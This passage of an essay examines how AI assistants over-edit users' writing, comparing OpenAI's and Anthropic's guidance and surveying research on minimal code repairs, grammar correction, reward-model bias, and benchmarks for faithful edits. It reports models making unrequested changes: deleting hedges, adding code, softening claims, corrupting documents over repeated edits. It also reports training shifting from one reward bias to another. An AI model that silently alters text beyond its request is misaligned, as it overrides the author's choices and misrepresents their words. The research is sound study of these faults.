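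OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, also asks models to look beyond the specific instructions they receive. When editing, a model that does this might avoid making a best man's speech sound like a memo, but it might also assume that a user who asked about typos wants a better essay. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. Its example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made.

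According to Mowshowitz's comparison, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* takes a different approach, relying more on character and judgment than on rules. Under it, Claude should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. In the message about the car, a model would be too literal if it corrected "tonite" but left "driving her too work" because the user had mentioned only spelling and "too" is a real word. A model would be too liberal if it reorganised an essay when the user wanted smoother sentences. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls the constitution a crucial part of training but warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it.

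### Arguments for a professional default

Many people use an assistant because they want to sound more professional. Alex, the scientist who wanted to remove a "Chinglish feeling", would have had little use for an edit that preserved it. Such writers have good reason to want this help. Employers were more likely to hire jobseekers who had help with the spelling and grammar of their résumés, and two AI graders took more points off essays for casual language than for grammatical errors.

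A vague request also leaves the model to choose a register. If someone pastes in a hurried note to a landlord and types "improve this", keeping the note's register is also a choice. People who expect a machine to clean up their text may draft more carelessly than they would write to a person, so the draft can be poor evidence of their voice.

The developer also has a stake in how the edited text reads. OpenAI lists protecting itself from reputational harm among its reasons for having a Model Spec, and a customer may well blame ChatGPT if a letter it corrected still reads badly. Publishers have long imposed a house style on their authors for a similar reason.

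### Arguments for the author's own register

The comparison with publishers is weaker than it looks, because a publisher puts its name on the book, shares the legal risk, and usually tells the author about the house style in advance. OpenAI does none of this when ChatGPT edits a tenant's note to a landlord. The landlord may never learn that ChatGPT helped, and if they do notice, it will probably be because the note is so polished.

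The author has to answer for every sentence. If the edited message promises a visit after nine, the friend will be annoyed with the sender, not the model. Defenders of polishing can reply that the sender read the edit and chose to use it. Using the edit does make the sender responsible for the promise, but it doesn't justify the change. People can only choose between versions when they know how the versions differ, so an unannounced change takes that choice away, particularly from authors who glance over an edit as Daniel did.

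Someone's usual way of writing can also be evidence that a text is theirs. A father who receives an urgent request for money in an unfamiliar style has reason to suspect a scammer, and a student accused of using AI might point to earlier essays in the same style. Courts in England and Wales require witness statements to use the witness's own words where practicable. In all of these cases, an edit that improves the writing could leave the author worse off.

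Polishing everyone's text the same way also changes some users' writing more than others'. An office worker who already writes standard English might lose two contractions, while a speaker of African American Language (AAL) could lose the grammar of every sentence. Training could make this worse if reward models score the dialect lower, as some tests suggest. Defenders of polishing can fairly reply that the assistant didn't create employers' prejudices, and that the applicant is the one who goes without a job if the model doesn't accommodate them. Opponents can accept that and still object to the model making the decision. An applicant would want to know how readers are likely to react before choosing, but a silent conversion to standard English withholds that information and makes the choice for them.

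Asking about register before every short edit would annoy users, so an assistant needs a default. The best argument for editing lightly by default is that users can more easily see when it was the wrong choice. Someone who wanted more polish can see that the text is still plain and ask again, but someone who wanted less may never notice that the assistant removed "again" or "perhaps". The argument is weaker for people writing in a second language, who may not be able to tell that a corrected letter is still too casual for a bank. A short note about tone would help them more than a rewrite or a correction without comment. On balance, the reasons for polishing support offering it freely, but they give much less support for applying it when the user asked for a narrower edit.

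### How copy editors handle the same problem

Copy editors, who have faced this problem for much longer, commonly distinguish light, medium and heavy edits and agree on the level with the client before starting. A light edit corrects errors and inconsistencies. A medium edit also repairs clumsy or wordy sentences, and a heavy edit may rewrite and reorganise whole passages. An editor who rewrites paragraphs during a light edit has done the job badly, even if the new paragraphs are good.

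When a sentence could mean two things, editors usually ask the author which is intended instead of picking one meaning. The copy editor in the University of Michigan's comparison did this, but the model did not. Editors also mark their changes so that the author can reject them, traditionally by writing "stet", Latin for "let it stand". They make some corrections without marking them, such as deleting double spaces, but they normally tell the author what kinds.

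Some copyediting practices don't suit a chatbot. A copy editor may spend weeks on a book, but few people want a margin full of queries on a text to a friend. OpenAI also prefers its models to produce something immediately usable, such as a complete email, over something that requires further work from the user. That preference is a reason against showing changes, since the user would have to work through a marked-up draft. Still, an assistant could treat "fix the typos" as a request for a light edit and "make this better" as a request for a medium one, and it could mention the one or two changes that affect the meaning.

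### Tone rules and content rules

Developers have more reason to apply content rules to the user's text than tone rules. A threat frightens the person who receives it whether it is written in the user's style or the assistant's, so a developer has a reason to care about threats that it doesn't have for contractions.

OpenAI relaxes some of its content rules for text that a user supplies. Its models may translate, summarise or correct the grammar of restricted or sensitive material, provided they add nothing disallowed and don't refine dangerous details. If a user wants to know how to ask in German whether cannabis is legal and where to get it, the model should just translate the question. OpenAI reasons that transforming text the user already has adds little risk, and that simpler tools can do the same job.

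If rules against harmful content can give way because the user supplied the words, rules about tone would presumably give way more easily. The comparison is imperfect because the exception rests on the low risk of harm, whereas tone rules are meant to make replies useful, and a job application in the wrong tone could still be bad for the user. But OpenAI does at least distinguish between what the user supplied and what the model adds, and over-editing ignores this distinction.

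Factual errors fall in between. A wrong date in someone's article has nothing to do with tone, and the author would usually want to know about it. The code example suggests that in a chat, the assistant should point out the error and let the author decide.

### Four requests

These considerations suggest that the model should change only what the user asked it to change and mention anything else that seems worth changing. If the request doesn't say how much to change, the model should choose a register that suits the text and its intended reader, rather than use the assistant's usual tone. Rules about content still apply. The following cases are invented, and they get harder as it becomes less clear what the user asked for or what counts as an error.

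A tenant asks for a grammar check of an opinion piece for the local paper. The rule works well here. Sarcasm, hedges and the argument all stay, so softening the conclusion, as GPT-5 mini did in one student's essay, would be out of bounds. Suppose the piece contains this sentence:

> The committee member were warned about the damp in March.

A mismatch between subject and verb is plainly an error, but it can have two possible corrections. The user may have meant "the committee members were warned", which is an accusation against several people, or "the committee member was warned", which is an accusation against one. A model that picks the likelier version without comment could put a false accusation in print, so it should ask, or at least point out the choice. The rule of correcting grammatical errors is less helpful with a deliberate fragment such as "Not once.", which a strict grammar check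 would flag but columnists often write. If the rest of the piece is free of errors, the author probably meant it.

The second user speaks African American Language (AAL) and wants the grammar fixed in a cover letter for a job in a shop. One sentence reads:

> Customers be asking for me by name.

In African American Language (AAL), the "be" in "customers be asking for me by name" means that this happens regularly. A model that changes it to "customers are asking for me by name" produces standard English but weakens the claim, since the new sentence could describe a single afternoon. "Customers often ask for me by name" keeps the meaning. It is harder to decide whether the original sentence contains an error. It follows the grammar of its own dialect, but most employers expect standard English in a cover letter, and the applicant may have asked for help for that very reason. Both readings fit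 the request to "fix the grammar", so a model can't use a rule about scope to choose between them.

Inferring the answer from who the applicant seems to be would also be presumptuous. In a similar example, a user in traditional dress asks for dinner recipes, and OpenAI counts suggestions based on the user's apparent culture as a violation. In a chat, the model could correct the spelling and ask one question about the dialect, which is a small burden for a letter that matters. If a tool can't ask, Standard English may be the safer guess for this kind of letter, as long as the applicant can see and undo the changes.

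The third user pastes in wedding vows and types "make these better". A professional tone would be absurd, and OpenAI's own tone rules allow for that, because the context is enough to override a guideline. But the open request leaves the model a lot of freedom, and the rule limits only the direction of the changes, not their number. One line of the vows might be:

> I'll try to listen even when I'm tired.

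A model that avoids hedging could turn a hedged vow into "I will always listen to you". The new line is smoother and more romantic, but it makes a different promise, probably one the speaker had good reason not to make. Clichés are harder to judge. OpenAI tells its models to avoid them by default, and an editor might cut "you're my rock" from a magazine article, but in vows it could be an old joke between the couple. A rule about scope can't settle which it is. Offering two or three suggestions would leave the couple's own words in place, although a groom with only an hour left might prefer a finished version.

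The last user has written a furious, swearing-filled complaint to an airline about a lost suitcase and wants the typos fixed. An OpenAI guideline reserves profanity for clearly appropriate contexts, but the rule against unrequested changes outranks it, so the model should keep the swearing and correct its spelling. The model could add that the airline may take a calmer letter more seriously. This would fit the newer guidance on angry emails, but someone who asked only about typos might find even one sentence of advice irritating.

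The 2025 Spec went further in a similar case. A user tired of missing out on promotions asks for a resignation letter to hand in the next day, and the model has access to earlier conversations showing that the user is saving for a home. OpenAI wants the model to pause and suggest alternatives before drafting anything. The model has less reason to hold back corrections to the complaint, because the user has already written it and can send it as it is.

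Swearing at an airline in a complaint is a matter of tone, but telling a named baggage clerk "I know where you park" reads as a threat. OpenAI's exception for user-supplied text covers only restricted and sensitive content, and its rule against facilitating illicit behaviour still applies. It is debatable whether correcting a comma in a threat facilitates it. The correction adds almost no danger, but most people would think a model had behaved badly if it detected the threat and just fixed the punctuation. Insults aimed at the clerk are even less clear-cut. OpenAI tells its models not to engage in gratuitous abuse unless a user explicitly instructs them to, and "fix the typos" is not obviously such an instruction.

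If the same user had typed "make this more effective", the request would cover removing the swearing, which might help get the suitcase back. But some people complain mainly to let a company know how angry they are, and for them the calmer letter would be less effective. If the draft doesn't make clear which the user wants, the model would have to ask.

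## Ways to keep edits faithful

The easiest remedy is to ask the model to leave the rest of the text alone. In van Nuenen's experiment on personal stories, asking the model to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes in style by about a third but mostly left their direction the same. The effect of such instructions is easier to measure in code, because researchers who plant an error know exactly what needs to change.

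### Small repairs in code

Zhu and colleagues planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short, working Python functions, for example by reversing a comparison. They kept only the functions that then failed their tests. The smallest repair is to undo the bug, which means changing a single token (a name, number or symbol) in half of the functions and never affects more than two lines. Models often changed far more than that. To fix a bug that needed one changed line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks that no test required.

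The researchers measured the surplus by comparing the model's repair with the smallest one:

excess = d(buggy code, model's repair) − d(buggy code, smallest repair)

Here d is the share of tokens that differ. If the smallest repair changes 1 token in 100 and the model changes 21, the excess is 0.20. The average covers only repairs that pass the tests.

Three experienced developers then judged 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model had written them. In 97% of the pairs with a clear verdict, they considered the repair with the lower excess more faithful to the original. The measure isn't perfect, because a large repair is sometimes a different valid fix. When the researchers checked 100 repairs with a high excess, about 82% of the clear cases contained unnecessary changes.

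Adding a clause that asked the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible" lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, with a drop in all 50 combinations of model and settings. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. One version of GPT-5.5 nearly halved its excess, from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7, which already made few unnecessary changes, hardly changed. However, two-thirds of the average excess remained. Larger models were not reliably better either. In one family of Qwen models, the excess was 0.108 for the version with 14 billion parameters and 0.127 for the version with 32 billion.

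Users who don't know about the problem won't ask for restraint, so Zhu and colleagues also tried to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to edit with restraint. They used four training methods on about 4,100 programs with planted bugs, then tested the results on the same kinds of bug and on 20 new kinds.

| Training method | Passed, familiar bugs | Passed, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | Change in general coding score |
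|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the smallest repair | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| Imitating its own smallest working repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| DPO, smallest working repair preferred to largest | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 |

The model that imitated the smallest repairs learned to undo particular bugs but failed on more than half of new ones. Reinforcement learning gave the best balance between making repairs work and keeping them small. Each working repair scored 0.1 minus its excess, and each failed repair scored −0.2, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failure. When the researchers rewarded only correctness, the excess was 0.189, almost four times as high as with this reward.

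A model trained on examples of light edits might have the same problem, since it could learn the kinds of error in the examples without learning restraint in general. This is only a possibility, because the experiment involved small models and code.

### Why prose is harder

Prose has no equivalent of the tests used for code. A program can check that a function returns the right number, but not that an edited email still makes the same promise. Errors in prose also seldom have one smallest correction. For example, "committee member were warned" could become "committee members were warned" or "committee member was warned."

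Without tests, the formula can fail. In the message about the car, the smallest correction to "my sisters car broke down again" adds an apostrophe, which changes one word in six. An edit that leaves the apostrophe out and deletes "again" also changes one word in six, so its excess is zero, although it fixes nothing and loses a fact. In code, the tests would have rejected that repair before anyone measured its size.

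Grammar correction researchers avoid part of this problem by having people mark the errors in advance. Their results suggest that asking for minimal edits has a greater downside in prose than in code. It improved the code repairs, but in the grammar tests by Karpo and Chernodub it made models miss many more errors. A failed test clearly shows a bug in code, but in prose it is often unclear whether a phrase is wrong or just awkward.

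Karpo and Chernodub also tried to define that boundary by listing 25 categories of error and forbidding any other change. Adding the list to a prompt with worked examples helped two of the three strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but made GPT-5.4 and the cheaper commercial models slightly worse. Models also edited less when given longer batches. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 34% of sentences unchanged when given one at a time and 51% when given 120 together. In the long batches it made fewer unnecessary changes but missed more errors. A user with one short message can't easily benefit from this, although Karpo and Chernodub suggest adding other faulty sentences to the request and discarding the corrections to them.

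Developers can also change the training examples. Builders of grammar tools used to remove error-free sentences from their training data, but for *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, Staruch and colleagues gradually raised the share of examples that needed no edit. Their model is the specialised one that narrowly beat Gemini's best prompt. If models learn to polish partly from example edits, adding examples of good sentences left unchanged is an obvious and inexpensive step.

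### Rewards for human-like edits

In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) tried to teach a model restraint in making arguments from online discussions more appropriate, a much vaguer task than correcting grammar. The originals were abusive, overemotional, unclear or not seriously meant. The model had to list separate suggestions, each with a passage and its replacement, instead of rewriting the whole argument.

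Each suggestion had to pass three automatic checks:

- **Similarity:** an embedding model had to find the old and new sentences about as close in meaning as 99% of human edits are.
- **Fluency:** the sentence could not become less fluent when the model applied this edit alone.
- **Pattern:** the sequence of kept, deleted, added and replaced words had to resemble the sequences in human edits.

The standards came mainly from a collection of 172,692 human edits to Wikipedia, news articles and scientific papers. The reward combined the suggestions with their overall effect:

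reward = α × appropriateness of the edited argument + (1 − α) × share of suggestions that passed

The first term counted only the effect of suggestions that passed all three checks, so the model gained nothing from a drastic rewrite that made an argument polite.

Before training, 54% of Llama 3.1 8B's suggestions passed all three checks. After training, 67% did, compared with 62% for GPT-5 without special training. When the researchers rewarded appropriateness alone, the share fell to 32%. That version made 90% of the arguments appropriate, according to a classifier, compared with 42% for the restrained version and 40% for the untrained model. Restraint therefore greatly limited the gain in appropriateness on this task, at least in a single round of editing.

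The checks were also not equally useful. Dropping the pattern check from the reward raised the share of suggestions that passed all three checks to 71%, but lowered the number that passed. Human evaluators found only small differences between the trained and untrained models' suggestions, and only the difference in fluency was statistically significant.

Ziegenbein and colleagues then fed the model's output back to it until the classifier's ratings stopped improving, which took 11 rounds. By then, about two-thirds of the arguments were appropriate. Each edit stayed close to the sentence it changed, but the changes added up, and the similarity between the finished arguments and the originals fell from 0.74 to about 0.50. Checking edits one at a time therefore doesn't prevent the meaning from drifting gradually.

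Three native English speakers who hadn't written the arguments nevertheless ranked the 11-round version first for overall quality in 82% of cases. The first-round version, which they usually ranked lower, had stayed much closer to the originals. Using these rankings as preference data would have worked against the restraint that the reward had taught.

The checks would also miss some of the losses that matter most in a personal message. If an edit deletes "might", the sentence is still fluent and similar to the original, and the edit still follows a typical human pattern. The researchers also warn that such a system could be used for "tone policing", especially against people whose usual way of arguing differs from the norms in the training data.

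### Learning from users' corrections

A developer could also learn from what users do with a text after the model returns it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which a model writes a draft, the user changes it, and the training data consists of the request and both versions. From this data, a model can imitate the user's version, learn to prefer that version to the draft, or treat the amount of editing as a penalty to reduce.

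Misra and colleagues tested the first two methods, alone and in combination, but not the third. A language model simulated the users by editing emails and summaries to fit hidden preferences, such as "respectful, professional greeting and closing". The training data came from a simulated user that corrected everything that didn't fit its preferences. The figures below give the average amount of editing the simulated user did after training, relative to the length of the draft.

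| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Imitating the user's version | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Preferring it to the draft (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.34 |

Combining imitation with preference learning worked best for summaries, where preference learning alone did worse than no training. When the user in the training data corrected only some of the things it disliked, imitation alone barely reduced the editing of summaries (to 0.93), while the combination still cut it to 0.36.

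For a transformation task, the record could contain information that raters who didn't write the text can't supply. If the author of the message about the car changes "I'd be happy to stop by" back to "might come by", the two versions show that the AI's change was wrong. But the method counts an untouched draft as a success, so if someone glances at an edit and sends it, as the researcher Daniel did with minor tasks, the model would learn that nothing was lost. None of the simulated users in these experiments were careless in that way, and none had written the original text.

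### Correcting a reward model

Developers who already have a reward model may prefer to repair it. Several methods aim to remove a preference for superficial traits without retraining the model. A typical reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results to get a score. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only these weights.

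Length is the simplest example. The researchers first train a small extra network on pairs of chosen and rejected answers until one of its outputs follows length. Word counts teach it how much answers differ, and deliberately lengthened and shortened versions teach it which direction means longer. Then they find the pattern in h that rises and falls with that output. Calling this pattern C, they subtract part of it from the weights:

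new w = w − λ × (w·C ÷ C·C) × C

The dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding the products. A λ of 0 changes nothing, and a λ of 1 completely removes the score's dependence on the pattern.

Suppose h has only two numbers, one that tracks length and has a weight of 2, and one that tracks accuracy and has a weight of 1. A long, vague answer with the numbers 5 and 2 scores 12, while a short, accurate one with 2 and 4 scores 8. A λ of 0.8 reduces the weight on length from 2 to 0.4, so the vague answer scores 4.0 and the accurate one scores 4.8.

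A longer answer may really be better, so the researchers limit how much the correction may reduce accuracy on held-out comparisons. They prepare a correction for each of seven traits: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, flattery or undue agreement, and emojis. For a new set of answers, they apply the corrections for the traits that most affect its scores, which requires no new human judgments.

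Across five reward models, BiasReducer increased how often the better answer in a pair got the higher score. The average gains on three tests were 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The largest gain was on comparisons where style conflicted with people's choices, but it only raised the average from 33% to 51%, about the level of guessing. The correction also limited how much answers lengthened during training. A small Qwen model's answers grew from 274 to 331 words with an uncorrected reward model but only to 285 with the corrected one, with no loss of quality according to an AI judge.

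*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) describes a gentler method. It finds the neurons in a reward model that respond most strongly to traits such as length or bold text, and holds them at their median values while the model scores an answer. This changes fewer than 2% of the neurons. Overall accuracy on a standard test rose by less than 0.2 points in both reward models tested, and results on a harder test were mixed.

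Neither method covers register. BiasReducer could probably be extended to it, using matched casual and formal versions of the same answer as examples. But a reward model that ignored formality would score casual and polished edits of a casual message about equally, and an editor should favour the casual one. The score therefore has to depend on the source text, for example through a penalty on the distance between source and edit. Correcting the bias against hedging could be more directly useful, because it would remove one incentive to delete "perhaps".

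### When one bias replaces another

Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this by tuning a small Llama model with a penalty on length:

new score = old score − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100)

One experiment compared length penalties (λ) of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average expressed confidence also rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Tuning without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor factual accuracy, so the penalty caused these changes.

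One likely reason is that a model under pressure to be brief can save space by dropping hedges such as "I think" or "probably", and reward models tend to score the more confident result higher anyway. Lamparth and colleagues argue that unwanted traits are often correlated like this, so when developers suppress one, training shifts towards another.

Testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers provably can't show whether the correction worked, even if developers know the true quality of every answer. The same test results are compatible with a successful correction, a shift to another bias, or an overcorrection that makes answers worse. The outcome depends on the answers the tuned model goes on to write, which aren't in the test set. In a survey of 30 published works on such corrections, none reported enough to show that the correction had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

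They advise using the corrected reward model for some actual training, or at least to select answers, and then measuring several traits as well as correctness. They recommend doing this with at least two different starting models. Liu and colleagues trained two models and checked verbosity, flattery and quality, but their main training results leave out confidence.

A penalty on formal vocabulary could produce casual messages with invented feelings or missing hedges. Claude's rewrites of personal stories show what this might look like, though no such penalty was applied to them. They kept the stories' contractions but added lines like "Something inside me shifted". A penalty on distance from the source has a similar weakness. Deleting a hedge changes the text only slightly, so if the reward model scores confident prose higher, the gain may outweigh the small penalty.

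### Showing the changes

All these remedies leave some unwanted changes in place, and an interface can help authors find them. The simplest aid is the marked-up draft that copy editors already use. An ordinary program can produce one without AI by comparing the source text with the edit and highlighting every difference. Such a program would have saved the researchers who tested the University of Michigan's assistant much of the work of finding what it had changed.

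Marking edits matters more when a model edits the same document repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, from coding to music notation. After 20 interactions, three leading models of early 2026 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The errors were sparse but severe, so an author who read only a few passages could easily have missed them. The figure measures damage to content rather than style, and a crystallography file tolerates far fewer errors than an email.

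A marked-up draft gives a corrected comma and a deleted "might" the same prominence, and after a complete rewrite almost everything is highlighted. Separate suggestions are easier to judge if the writer can accept each one without the others. Ziegenbein and colleagues used a fluency check that supported this by rejecting any edit that would break the sentence when applied alone. They did not test whether writers made better decisions with such suggestions.

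In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) tested a cautious AI writing interface on 176 people, though for new writing rather than edits. The AI offered a suggestion only when the writer asked for one, and each suggestion was at most one sentence long and stayed grey until the writer accepted it. Writers still felt less ownership of their texts than when they wrote alone, by 0.85 to 1.0 points on a seven-point scale. The drop may be partly due to the tasks, because everyone wrote an email alone and a proposal and cover letter with AI.

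Half of the participants received suggestions based on a short sample of their own earlier writing. They reported 0.43 points more ownership than the others, which made up for almost half of the loss. They also took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI. A sense of ownership may therefore be a poor guide to voice, as writers' ratings of their own style were in the Maryland study. When an AI edits a text, that text is already a sample of the author's writing, but a two-line message contains little to imitate. Using a longer sample would mean giving the company more private text.

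### A benchmark for faithful edits

Developers tend to improve what they can measure, so a good test of faithful editing might help more than any single remedy. It would need real texts in several registers, including casual messages, and would pair them with both requests to fix only errors and more open-ended requests. Some texts should contain no errors, so that the right response to a request to fix only errors is to change nothing.

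For each fix-only request, several copy editors could supply acceptable corrections. The test could then measure the distance from the model's edit to the nearest of these:

unfaithful change = smallest d(model's edit, acceptable correction)

This avoids the flaw in the formula for code. The edit that deleted "again" and left out the apostrophe had no excess under that formula, but it differs from the correct version by two words out of six. The distance would mean much less for an open request, because no list of acceptable versions could be complete.

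The distance between the source and the edited text is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. People who hadn't seen the source could answer questions about the edited text, such as whether the sender has promised to come or whether the car has broken down before. The writer would decide which answers were right. This would catch the removal of a "might" that an embedding score would miss.

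Voice is harder to score. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, measure how often software can still identify the author after an edit. They used LUAR, the embedding model from the Maryland study, on posts by 50 bloggers. It matched 81.5% of the original posts to the right blogger, but only 15% after a small Qwen model rewrote them for clarity and professionalism. GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash caused losses nearly as large. Most of the loss remained even when the model was asked to preserve the author's voice. In a test with 20 of the bloggers, eight original posts were enough to identify each one, but with rewritten posts the success rate levelled off at about half, even with more posts.

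A conventional grammar corrector, which doesn't generate new text, lowered LUAR's success rate by 15 points, so even a perfect fix-only edit would probably lower it somewhat. The fair comparison is with a human editor's light correction of the same text, which Malik and Awan also recommend for future work. The score also depends on the choice of texts. Heavy rewriting hardly affected it on news articles, because each journalist's usual subject still identified them. Software may also recognise a writer by habits that the writer's friends wouldn't notice.

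A benchmark should have separate scores for errors fixed, unnecessary changes, and how well the edit preserves meaning, register and voice. In a single combined score, catching more typos could offset deleting hedges, and developers couldn't tell that one fault had replaced another.

No published benchmark appears to combine fix-only requests on casual messages with measures of meaning, register and voice, though some cover parts of this. The standard grammar tests, BEA-2019 and CoNLL-2014, contain thousands of sentences with marked corrections, but the sentences come mostly from essays and the tests don't measure voice. *HyperEdit* (2025), which presents a method for more precise editing, lists several other collections. InstrEditBench tests edits that follow instructions in several fields, XATU records the reasons for edits, and Beemo contains people's edits of machine-written text rather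 than machine edits of people's writing.
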